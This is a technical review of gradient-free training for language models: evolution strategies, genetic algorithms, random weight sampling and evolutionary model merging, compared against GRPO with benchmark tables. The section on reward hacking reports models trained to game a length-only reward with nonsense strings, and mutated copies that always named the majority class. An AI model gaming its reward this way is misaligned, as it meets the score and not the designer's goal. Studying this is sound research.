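| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B, evolution strategy | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Llama-3.2-1B, evolution strategy | Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO |
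|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 53.0 | 56.4 | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.4 | 80.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH | 59.1 | 63.2 | 32.2 | 35.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.2 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

GRPO was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by three or four points. The most informative result is for Llama on Countdown, where the evolution strategy scored almost the same in both studies, 16.8% and 15.2%, but GRPO scored 14.9% in one and 37.6% in the other. The evolution strategy's advantage over GRPO therefore did not replicate. Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy eroded the model's earlier abilities, a form of drift.

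Ba and colleagues used 32 perturbations for the evolution strategy and eight answers per question for GRPO to match the amount of arithmetic in the two methods. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics. GRPO gave the larger average gain when the model had one attempt, but the evolution strategy did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. Training with GRPO on GSM8K left the model worse than the original at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

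Variety helps when a model gets repeated attempts at a problem. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem per attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already work, so a rare correct answer may disappear.

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the evolution strategy typically matched reinforcement learning when models had two attempts at each problem and beat it when they had more. On three mathematics benchmarks, a seven-billion-weight model trained with the evolution strategy solved 84 problems that the original model had failed, and failed 24 that the original had solved. A published reinforcement learning version of the same model gained 52 and lost 106. Hayes's group includes Qiu and several other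 contributors to the 2025 paper, and for the larger models they compared their own training with other people's released models. But their results agree with Ba and colleagues' independent ones, including that reinforcement learning is usually better when the model has only one attempt.

An evolution strategy falls far behind exact gradients, but it can compete with GRPO because GRPO doesn't have exact gradients of the score either. A right-or-wrong reward has no slope, so GRPO estimates one from randomly sampled answers. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize, without direct evidence, that randomness at every token makes this estimate noisier as answers grow longer, whereas an evolution strategy draws its randomness once for the whole answer. A score for the whole model can also suit goals that are hard to break into single examples. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*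 (2026) uses an evolution strategy to make a model's statements about what it knows agree with its answers.

### Less reward hacking, on a small test

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the designer didn't want. Qiu and colleagues tested for it by rewarding a seven-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model for short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer was in length to the shortest correct answer, so a wrong answer of the right length received the full reward. With little or no KL penalty, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy, which had no KL penalty, never did this in the reported runs. Their rewards also varied much less between runs with different random seeds.

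They suggest that a model that hacks the reward may usually have few mutated neighbours that also score well, whereas an evolution strategy favours weights that have many. This is plausible, but the experiment used only two training questions, eight test questions and four runs per setting. A stronger KL penalty also stopped GRPO from hacking the reward.

Random mutation can also produce some hacks easily. On the chemistry task in Dufour and colleagues' tests, selection among randomly altered copies favoured those that always named the most common class. Many different mutations can make a model give the same answer every time, so averaging over neighbours would offer little protection against this kind of hack.

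### Without the averaging

A mutation-only genetic algorithm on a billion-weight model would test natural selection more directly. In the largest comparable run that Qiu and colleagues cite, Sanchez Carmona and colleagues (2024) evolved about 9.5 million weights of a language network, which did worse than an ordinary gradient method. Later work is often labeled misleadingly. *EA4LLM* (2025) calls its method an evolutionary algorithm, but its update is a score-weighted average. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), eight copies of a model compete, but they learn by reinforcement learning, and mutation changes their training settings instead of their weights. When the settings were good, selection without mutation beat independent training, which suggests that selecting among copies can help when gradients supply the variation.

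The closest tests are Ling and colleagues' random edits and the runs in which Dailey and colleagues applied only the best of 30 mutations. But Dailey and colleagues shrank each winning mutation before applying it, which a genetic algorithm doesn't do.

The shrinking matters because the weights have to stay inside the basin. A genetic algorithm passes on mutations at full size, and their sideways parts add up like a random walk. At a noise scale of 0.001, a lineage would accumulate noise of about 0.002 after four generations and 0.003 after nine, which is where Qwen2.5-7B starts to lose abilities. The evolution strategy takes 500 rounds to move as far as the genetic algorithm does in four. To stay within that distance for 500 generations, a genetic algorithm would need a noise scale of about 0.00009. In Liang and colleagues' tests of a seven-billion-weight model at 0.0001, the improved copies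 gained only about one question in 320, so selection would need a much longer test, or the loss itself, to distinguish better copies from lucky ones.

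## Starting from untrained weights

Mutation and selection can train a network from random weights if the task is simple enough. In 2017 a genetic algorithm evolved networks that played Atari video games, and in 2025 an evolution strategy trained a small language model without gradients. But that model learned little more than which letters tend to follow which. A larger obstacle to evolving a useful language model from random weights is that choosing the best copies supplies only a few bits of information per generation.

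### Networks that play Atari games

Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber published the best-known run of a plain genetic algorithm on large networks in 2017. Each network had about four million weights and chose joystick moves from the screen of a video game, and its fitness was its game score. Each generation had 1,000 mutated copies. The best 20 became parents, and each new copy was made by adding Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.002 to one parent's weights, without recombination. The best network also carried over unchanged.

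Across 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm did about as well as an evolution strategy and two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods of the time. Each method scored highest on some games. On a few, random guessing beat some of the gradient methods, so those games can't have required much skill. Atari also suits selection because points accumulate during play, so a random network may score a little by accident and a slightly better one scores a little more.

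### A language model without gradients

An evolution strategy moves the weights by a score-weighted average of many mutations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made this affordable for very large populations with a method called EGGROLL. A network stores most of its weights in large tables. Ordinarily, every copy needs its own full-sized table of random numbers for each of these, and moving all those numbers through memory takes much longer than the arithmetic. EGGROLL builds each mutation from two narrow tables instead:

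E = (1/√r) ABᵀ

For an m by n table of weights, A has m rows, B has n rows, and each has only r columns of random numbers. With r = 1, mutating an 8,192 by 8,192 table takes 16,384 random numbers instead of 67 million.

This also makes the copies cheaper to run. If M is the parent's table and u is a layer's input, the mutated layer computes

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ

The term uMᵀ takes most of the compute, but it uses the same weights for every copy, so a processor can handle the whole population in one large multiplication. The other term takes very little. For large models and populations, EGGROLL ran more than a hundred times as fast as an ordinary evolution strategy, and reached up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

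With r = 1, every row of a mutation is a multiple of the same list of numbers. This severely restricts each mutation, but not the average of many. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update of an ordinary evolution strategy approaches the gradient as networks grow, provided that the length of a mutation, σ√d for d weights, shrinks towards zero. EGGROLL's update does the same under somewhat stricter conditions. They also trained small networks from random weights on 16 game and control tasks, and EGGROLL beat an ordinary evolution strategy on seven, matched it on seven and lost on two.

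Their language model reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. It has six layers and, by the formula they give, about 4.9 million weights, each a whole number between −127 and 127. The program makes copies of the model in pairs with opposite mutations. For each pair, it records only which copy predicted the text better, or that they tied. It then adds up the results for each weight and moves the weight by one if the total passes a threshold.

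The loss is measured in bits per byte. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes scores 8. Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, with 16 stretches of text per update. The largest population reached 3.40. A Transformer (the standard design for language models) of the same depth and width, trained by plain gradient descent on the same amount of text per update, reached 3.58. The evolved model used about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

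Both models predicted text poorly. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that, in English without capitals or punctuation, knowing just the previous letter leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty per character. The training text here is harder to predict than Shannon's, but modern language models get below 1 bit per byte. The gradient-trained model was also a weak baseline. Developers normally train Transformers with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, because the plain form usually does much worse. The two models also have different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The experiment shows that an evolution strategy can pretrain a language model, but not that it can compete with gradient-based training.

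A population of two copies did far worse than larger populations, although similar two-copy methods can fine-tune a pretrained model, and Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs with only 30. Extra copies stopped helping unless the amount of text grew with them. With four stretches of text per update, a million copies did no better than a quarter of a million. Near-optimal results required roughly one stretch of text for every 4,096 copies.

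### When every copy scores zero

Gan and Isola also tried RandOpt, their method of picking and combining the best random changes, on models without pretraining. They made 3,000 randomly changed copies and combined the answers of the best 50 by voting on Countdown problems. Accuracy stayed near zero at every model size they tested. They conclude that RandOpt is unsuitable for training large networks from scratch.

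Practically every copy of an untrained model scores zero when answers are marked right or wrong, so more generations wouldn't help until some copy happened to solve a problem. The loss reflects much smaller improvements, because a copy that gives the letter "e" slightly more probability already predicts English slightly better. This is why EGGROLL's language model could improve from the start and RandOpt's copies could not. RandOpt's failure is strong evidence against evolving a model from scratch on a right-or-wrong score, but weaker evidence against doing so on the loss.

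### The chance of drawing a trained network

A random draw of weights could in principle produce a working language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how likely this is for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. The weights are drawn from the distribution that developers use to initialise the model, and a draw succeeds if the resulting network behaves almost exactly like the trained one. The test is that its KL divergence from the trained model is below 0.01, which means that its loss per token at predicting the trained model's choices is less than 0.01 higher than the trained model's own.

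Nobody could make enough draws to count the hits, so Scherlis and Belrose estimate the size of the region that contains them. They start at the trained weights, pick a random direction and find how far they can go before the divergence reaches 0.01. If r is that distance and n is the number of weights, the volume of the region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. In two dimensions, this is the rule that area grows with the square of the radius.

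With 31 million dimensions, the average is very hard to estimate. A direction in which the region extends 1% farther counts for about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as much, so nearly all the volume lies along rare, long directions that a random sample misses. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sample flatter directions more often, using information that Adam already keeps about each weight's gradients, and correct for the uneven sampling. The method can easily underestimate the volume but very rarely overestimates it by much, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate. They also account for how likely each point is under the initial distribution.

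The resulting chance is about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The true chance is probably higher, and they write that it is unclear how close their estimates are. The standard for a hit is also stricter than necessary, but relaxing it makes little difference. In their measurements, the volume grew roughly in proportion to the cutoff raised to the power n/2. If that relationship holds up to a divergence of 1, which would allow a much worse copy, the chance rises only to about 1 in 10³²⁹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

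The estimate also leaves out equivalent models with different weights. For example, reordering the units within a layer changes the weights but not the output. A layer of 1,024 units has about 10²⁶⁴⁰ possible orders, so counting them all would remove only about 2,640 of the estimate's 360 million zeros. A more serious omission is the unknown number of models that predict text equally well but differently. Even so, random drawing looks hopeless for a language model, as Schmidhuber and colleagues held for realistic tasks in general.

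### Guess and check

Random guessing succeeds on tiny problems, so researchers can test whether the networks it finds also work on new data. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a small image network with over 10,000 weights. They gave it between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits, and repeatedly drew all the weights at random until the network classified every training image correctly. The guessed networks classified new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Fitting the training images did not guarantee this result, because the same network can also fit them while getting 10,000 test images wrong.

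Chiang and colleagues explain this with the volume hypothesis, the idea that weights that work on new data take up much more space than weights that fit only the training data. But their comparison matched networks by training loss. In the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that gradient descent would do "much much better" without this matching.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the apparent tie between guessing and gradient descent to a poor choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had started gradient descent from weights between −1 and 1. Weights that large make the network's predictions very confident, so once it classifies the training images correctly, its loss is almost zero, the gradient nearly vanishes, and training stops before the network has improved much. With 16 training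 images of the digits 0 and 7, guessed networks averaged 82.8% on new images and gradient-trained ones 83.6%. Standard, smaller starting weights raised gradient descent to 96.3% but made no difference to guessing, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change which digit it predicts.

Guessed networks are still far better than chance. *Neural Redshift* (2024) offers a possible explanation, which is that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data often fits new data too. The paper also reports that guess-and-check works with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to lack this tendency. Scherlis and Belrose found related evidence in an image network with 3.4 million weights. When they trained it to fit its training images but do badly on held-out ones, it ended up in a smaller region of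 weight space than a normally trained network.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for networks drawn at random from all those that fit the data. If a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a randomly drawn larger one of width W and depth D makes errors at a rate of at most roughly

wdWD / n

where n is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. The reason is that each small network has a huge number of larger equivalents, which outnumber the large networks that fit the examples by accident. Madhow and Wang note that nobody could feasibly run this method.

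The difficulty is the number of guesses needed. A network that labels images at random fits 16 of them once in 65,536 tries and 32 of them once in 4.3 billion. Real networks deviate from these odds, but Peleg and Hein also found that the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of images. Wider networks fitted the images as often as narrow ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that the number of weights matters less than how many of them the task constrains. Deeper networks fitted them less often.

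### How many bits selection supplies

Each generation builds on the last, so evolution doesn't have to find working weights in a single random draw. But keeping a fraction p of the copies in each generation provides at most log₂(1/p) bits of information about which weights work. That is 12.3 bits for keeping the best of 5,000 copies and 6.6 bits for keeping the top 1%. When only the best copy is kept, doubling the population raises this limit by just one bit.

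Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. This is probably too high, because their method tends to underestimate the volume. Selecting the best of 5,000 copies would take at least 97 million generations to supply that many bits.

Other researchers have measured how much information a trained model can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models hold up to about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues put the capacity of GPT-style models for memorising text at about 3.6 bits. These figures measure stored content, whereas the Pythia estimate measures how precisely the weights must be set to reproduce a model's behaviour. Taking the lowest figure, 2 bits per weight, selection would need at least this many generations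 to fill a model:

| Weights in the model | Bits needed | Keeping the best of 5,000 | Keeping the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 9.8 million | 0.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 500 million | 1 billion | 81 million | 151 million |
| 7 billion | 14 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.1 billion |

At one generation per second, selecting the best of 5,000 copies each time, the seven-billion-weight model would take 36 years even if every selection were perfectly informative. Most would be far less informative, because scores are noisy and the best copy carries many useless changes along with the helpful ones.

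This limit doesn't prevent Atari networks from evolving, because they need so little information. Keeping 20 networks out of 1,000 provides at most 5.6 bits per generation. A hundred generations therefore provide at most 560 bits to set four million weights, most of which can take almost any value.

In the 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay calculated how fast a population gains information through selection in a simple model of inheritance. Each gene is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right ones. Parents produce twice as many offspring as can survive, and the fitter half survives, so selection supplies at most one bit of information per generation. With mutation alone, a population whose genes are already mostly right gains at best about one more correct gene per generation, however long the genome is. Faster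 mutation gives selection more variation but also breaks more correct genes. Recombination raises the gain per generation to roughly the square root of the number of genes.

The limit on selection assumes that mutations are random and that the only information passed on is which copies survived. A method that uses every score can learn much more. EGGROLL's largest population has 524,288 pairs of copies. Each pair supplies up to 1.6 bits, because either copy can win or the two can tie. That adds up to as many as about 830,000 bits per update, compared with 20 for picking the single best of the million copies. Many of those bits are noise or repeat what other pairs supply, but the difference helps explain how an evolution strategy could pretrain a language model.

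The limit also matters much less for a pretrained model, because it may need very little further information. Gan and Isola cite a 2026 result by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks with only 13 parameters updated. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 208 bits, which selecting the best of 5,000 copies each generation could in principle supply in 17 generations.

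## Combining copies by merging their weights

An organism with two parents can inherit a useful gene from each. The nearest equivalent for neural networks is merging, which usually means averaging the parents' weights. Merging works well when the parents are fine-tuned versions of one model, and usually fails when developers trained each parent from scratch. Since 2024, researchers have used merging to breed language models that beat all their parents on some tasks, but these models combine skills that their parents had already learned through gradient descent.

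### The barrier between two models

The simplest merge of models A and B is

θ(λ) = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

where λ is A's share, between 0 and 1. As λ rises, the weights travel in a straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises above the parents' average on the way:

barrier = max over λ of L(θ(λ)) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

If the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity.

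*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) measured barriers between separately trained language models. One pair consisted of two Pythia models with 6.9 billion weights each, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection without duplicates. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text were 13.4 and 13.0, but the model halfway between them had a perplexity of 558, which is a barrier of 3.74 in log perplexity.

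Models with a shared history usually have no such barrier. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network, then continued training from the same weights in separate runs that used the data in different orders. According to *Task Vector Descent* (2026), the straight path between the final models had a low loss if the shared training had lasted long enough. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues reported in the same year that models fine-tuned from one pretrained network stayed in its basin, even when they were trained on different tasks. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) presents this as a theorem and derives linear mode connectivity, the existence of a low-loss straight path, from it. The derivation assumes that the basin is roughly convex, which is most of what needs proving, so the support for linear mode connectivity is experimental.

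The parabola approximation shows why a short distance helps. Where it holds, the loss at the midpoint is

½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)] − ⅛(θ_A − θ_B)ᵀH(θ_A − θ_B)

When the loss has positive curvature between two parents, the midpoint of their weights has a lower loss than the parents have on average. Fine-tuning often moves a model's weights only a short distance. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured a distance of 26 units for Qwen2.5-7B.

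### Why unrelated networks clash

Suppose a network has two units. The first passes on the input x if it is positive and otherwise gives zero, the second does the same for y, and the output is the first minus the second. Another network computes the same function with its units in the opposite order. If the two networks' weights are averaged, each unit receives half of x plus half of y, and its output weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The merged network therefore always outputs zero. Swapping the second network's units before averaging removes the problem.

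Before researchers understood this, the groups of Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov each found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks in 2018. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits them with the first observation of mode connectivity. A curved path doesn't help with averaging two models, because the average lies on the straight line between them. Rahim Entezari and colleagues then conjectured that the loss would also be low along the straight line once the networks' units were in matching order.

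Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, developed three ways to find that order. They connected separately trained image networks with no barrier, but gave a counterexample to the general conjecture. *BUMP* (2026) notes that their method worked only with one kind of normalization and with networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual. Width may matter more than order, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that wide enough networks could be averaged successfully without reordering.

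Language models have further symmetries. For example, a Transformer computes the same outputs if someone rotates its internal coordinates and adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus and colleagues, 2025) used such symmetries to find the first low-barrier straight paths between separately trained GPT-2 models. Li and Shen took this to larger models by using gradients to adjust both parents until the blends between them had a low loss. These are their barriers for three sizes of Pythia:

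| Weights | No matching | Matching by comparing weights | Matching with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The barrier for the 6.9-billion-weight pair also fell to 0.18, but a pair of seven-billion-weight OLMo models still had a barrier of 1.53.

The merged models work less well than these low barriers suggest. Li and Shen matched the models using Wikipedia text and measured the barrier on more Wikipedia text. A nine-to-one blend of the two largest Pythia models reached a perplexity of 9.7, better than either parent, which suggests that the procedure partly trained the blends on that kind of text. On a test of science questions, the matched merge of the one-billion-weight models scored 64%, compared with 84% for an original model and 36% for the unmatched merge. On another test, the matched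 merge scored 37%, compared with 57% for an original model and 29% for the unmatched merge.

Mutated copies of one model avoid most of this trouble, because their units start in the same order.

### Evolving a recipe

A more flexible kind of merging uses task vectors. The task vector of a fine-tuned model is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights:

τₖ = θₖ − θ_base

The merged model is then

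θ_new = θ_base + Σₖ λₖτₖ

With two task vectors and both λs set to ½, the result is the plain average of the two parents' weights. The λs don't have to add up to 1, so a merge can set both to 1 and keep each parent's changes in full.

Changes from different parents can still cancel or interfere with each other. A method called TIES keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, finds the direction in which the changes to each weight mostly point, and averages only the changes that agree with it. DARE sets a random share of the changes to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by ten.

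Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, used an evolutionary search to choose the settings for a combination of TIES and DARE. The parent models were three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, one trained for Japanese and two for mathematics in English. The researchers wanted a model that could solve arithmetic word problems in Japanese.

The search mutated only the recipe's six numbers, which set each parent's weight and the share of that parent's changes to keep. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES drew batches of recipes from a bell curve, then shifted and reshaped the curve towards those that scored best. Each recipe's score was the merged model's accuracy on 1,069 translated GSM8K problems. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. After 1,000 trials, Akiba and colleagues kept the best recipe and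 tested it on 250 other problems.

| Model | Accuracy on the test (%) |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before fine-tuning | 2.0 |
| Japanese parent | 9.6 |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4 and 30.0 |
| Merge by TIES, standard settings | 4.4 |
| Merge by TIES and DARE, standard settings | 35.2 |
| Merge by TIES and DARE, evolved settings | 52.0 |
| Best parent after gradient training on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 |

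With only 250 problems, the sampling error is about 3 points, much smaller than the gain. The method also still worked when the researchers added unrelated parents, such as German and biomedical models. In a slightly modified version of the search, accuracy was 50.0% with no unrelated parents, 48.4% with four and 40.8% with eight.

Most later systems also evolve the recipe. *Model Merging* (2026) describes searches with just 25 recipes and seven rounds. *EvoGM* (2026) replaces random mutation of the recipe with a generator that learns from earlier results. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that Bayesian optimization finds similarly good recipes with fewer evaluations, so evolution isn't essential even for finding recipes.

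### Evolving the models themselves

M2N2, a system described in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), instead keeps a population of models in an archive and repeatedly crosses two of them. The program picks a random point in the list of weights and a mixing ratio. The child gets a mix of its parents' weights in that ratio before the point and in the opposite ratio after it. At the most extreme ratio, the child takes its first part entirely from one parent and the rest from the other, much like a chromosome formed by crossover. A child enters the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

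M2N2 also maintains variety among the models. Models that solve the same test question share a limited amount of reward, so a model earns more reward for solving a question that few others can. After choosing one parent, the program favours a partner that does well where the first does badly.

Abrantes and colleagues crossed a mathematics model with one trained to shop on websites, both descended from Llama-2-7B, using 1,000 evaluations. The mathematics model scored 74.2% on GSM8K and 0 on the shopping test, while the shopping model scored 6.3% and 88.9. The evolved model scored 40.2% and 86.8. It had the best average, but it lost nearly half of the mathematics model's GSM8K score.

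GENOME combines crossover, mutation and selection. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) first used gradients to train ten experts, each with its own small set of extra weights for a two-billion-weight Gemma model. Random mixtures of these experts formed a population of ten. Fitter models were more likely to become parents, and a child's weights were an average that favoured the fitter parent. Each model then had a 30% chance of mutation, which added Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.001 to about a fifth of its extra weights. Selection kept the best models and filled the remaining places at random, with higher-scoring models more likely to be chosen.

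After ten rounds of selection on 200 questions, GENOME scored 49.3% on GSM8K, compared with 40.8% for the best expert, and 35.3% on the reading test DROP, compared with 30.4%. An extended version, GENOME+, also moves models towards the best ones found so far and takes a vote of the top three. It scored 47.1% on DROP, but only 37.0% without the vote. The advertised gain of 54.8% is the relative increase from the best expert's 30.4% to 47.1%.

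### Selection or inheritance?

In Akiba and colleagues' experiment, merging with standard settings beat the best parent by 5 points, and searching for better settings added another 17. On those figures, selection accounts for about three quarters of the gain. But a skilled person might have found better settings by hand, so some of the 17 points may not need evolution.

But the search only had to find six numbers that let one model combine skills its parents already had. One of the mathematics parents already solved 83% of GSM8K problems in English, and the Japanese parent could already handle Japanese. Gradient training had produced the differences between the parents that selection then combined. If all three parents had been identical copies of Mistral-7B, every task vector would have been zero and no recipe could have changed anything.

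Zhang, Ye and colleagues removed parts of GENOME+ one at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Version | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best original expert | 26.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| Full GENOME+ | 31.0 | 51.2 | 47.1 |
| No crossover | 30.3 | 48.9 | 45.1 |
| No mutation | 29.7 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| Random survivors | 26.8 | 45.0 | 38.5 |

Choosing survivors at random reduced the gains most, but 40% of the gain on GSM8K and nearly half of the gain on DROP remained. This doesn't show what happens without any selection, because GENOME+ still used scores to decide which models to imitate and which would vote. Removing mutation or crossover lowered scores by one to three points, little more than the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions.

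The version without crossover isn't a test of mutation alone either, since its population began as mixtures of the ten experts. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their system, AC/DC, merges models, adds noise to them and tests them on new tasks that a larger model writes. When they removed the noise, the share of questions that at least one evolved model could solve fell by at most about 1.2 percentage points.

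Dai and colleagues acknowledge that AC/DC finds new skills mainly by crossover and that the abilities of its starting models limit it. Those models must also descend from the same base, and heavily fine-tuned ones merge poorly. The benefit of having many evolved models is modest. Averaged across four model families, eight of them covered 2 percentage points more of the questions than eight attempts by one ordinary model.

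Abrantes and colleagues left mutation out of their language-model runs because, they write, "random mutations don't work well on large models". They didn't test this. They compared merging with mutation alone only on an image network, whose 19,210 weights started at random values. A genetic algorithm with crossover led one without it for about the first 12,000 steps, then fell behind because its models had become too alike. M2N2, which preserves variety, beat both. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test that evolves copies of one large language model by random mutation, with and without merging.

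### Why shuffling genes speeds up selection

Without recombination, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can't end up in the same descendant. Their lineages compete, and one mutation disappears unless it arises again in the winning lineage. Recombination can put both into the same offspring, an advantage that biologists call the Fisher–Muller effect.

David MacKay's model of inheritance, in which each gene is either right or wrong, shows how large the advantage can be. With 10,000 genes, each with an even chance of being right, the number of right genes averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. If the fitter half of the population survives, the survivors average about 40 more right genes than the whole generation. When the survivors shuffle their genes, their children keep that higher average and vary almost as much as before, so the next round of selection can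 add nearly 40 more. If each child instead copies a single parent, the fittest line soon takes over and the initial variety runs out, so further gains depend on new mutations.

The limit of log₂(1/p) bits per generation, where p is the fraction that survives, applies to a single line of descent. If 1,000 out of 2,000 offspring survive, selection has made about 2,000 yes-or-no choices. Without recombination, the whole population eventually descends from one of those survivors, so the choices about the other lines are lost. Recombination lets one descendant inherit the results of many choices.

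### What changes when the weights are averaged

If two copies have each improved their score by one unit by changing their weights in different directions, averaging them keeps half of each improvement. Shuffling their genomes instead could keep both in full. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares averaging to blending inheritance, the old idea that offspring are an average of their parents. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that, under blending, a rare useful trait would be halved at every cross. Similarly, averaging N models shrinks a change found in only one of them to 1/N of its size.

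Blending also reduces variety. If every child is the average of two unrelated parents, the variance among the children is half the variance among the parents. After ten rounds, less than a thousandth of the original variance remains, apart from what new mutations add. M2N2's split point reduces the blending, but cutting a list of weights at an arbitrary place can separate weights that only work in combination.

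Averaging has another advantage for small random mutations, though. The copies' sideways movements largely cancel, as in an evolution strategy, so the search can use larger mutations. In the parabola approximation, with exact scores and the best noise scale for each method, averaging the best two of 30 copies gains about 3.3 units of |g|²/tr(H), and averaging the best 15 gains about 4.5, compared with 2.1 for the best copy alone and 15 for an evolution strategy, which also learns from the worst copies. The argument for recombination therefore partly applies, because averaging lets one descendant benefit from many selection decisions. When scores barely distinguish good copies from lucky ones, as in Dufour and colleagues' test of averaging, those decisions contain little useful information to combine.

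Gilestro tested merging on language models that had learned different skills by gradient training. On easy tasks, merges of three specialists built on a seven-billion-weight model scored 87%, while the best specialist scored 81%. On harder tasks, averaging only matched the best specialist, at 41%, and sending each question to the right specialist scored 50%. Dilution matters more when the base model can't already do the task.

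Repeated merging did worse in an experiment by Gilestro, who ran three lineages of a 1.5-billion-weight model for six generations and trained each on one new skill per generation. Lineages that never merged ended with an average accuracy of 80%, and those that merged at every opportunity ended with 27%. When the program could reject a merge that scored no better than its parent, the population finished at 79%. It had led the lineages that never merged early on, 68% to 60%, but the program ended up rejecting every merge. Adding selection between lineages didn't give merging a lasting advantage either.

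The damage from a merge depended more on what the parents had learned than on how far apart their weights were. Among 39 pairs of specialists, most of the damage occurred in pairs that had learned contradictory conventions, such as one parent answering "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Parents that had merely trained for longer on different tasks merged much better. The parent models in Gilestro's study diverged through training, so this is only indirect evidence about random mutation. But if copies that have accumulated independent random noise also remain compatible, averaging N of them would shrink that noise by a factor of √N and move the result closer to their common ancestor.

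## Drift when selection is weak or absent

A line of copies that nobody selects takes a random walk through weight space. If each copying adds independent noise of scale σ to every weight, the variances add up. After T successive copies, a weight has typically moved by

σ√T

and the whole model by σ√(dT), where d is the number of weights. With steps of 0.0001, each weight wanders about 0.01 in 10,000 copies. That is well outside the basin of Qwen2.5-7B, which in Chen and colleagues' tests began to lose abilities at a noise scale of 0.002 to 0.003 and could no longer program at 0.006. It would reach the first of these after 400 to 900 copies and the second after 3,600. Steps a tenth of the size would allow a hundred times as many copies.

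T is the number of successive copies in a chain, not the total number of copies. If every model is copied once per generation, the population doubles each time and reaches a billion after only 30 generations. At this noise scale, their weights would have moved by about 0.0005.

T unselected steps have the same effect as a single mutation with noise scale σ√T, so tests of single mutations can be used to predict drift. Based on Liang and colleagues' measurements of a seven-billion-weight model, 100 successive copies with steps of 0.0001 would lower its GSM8K score by about 1 point on average, and 11% of lineages would still score above the original. After 900 copies, the average drop would be 6 points, and almost no lineages would score above the original. In the parabola approximation, the expected loss rises by ½Tσ² tr(H).

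### A measured random walk

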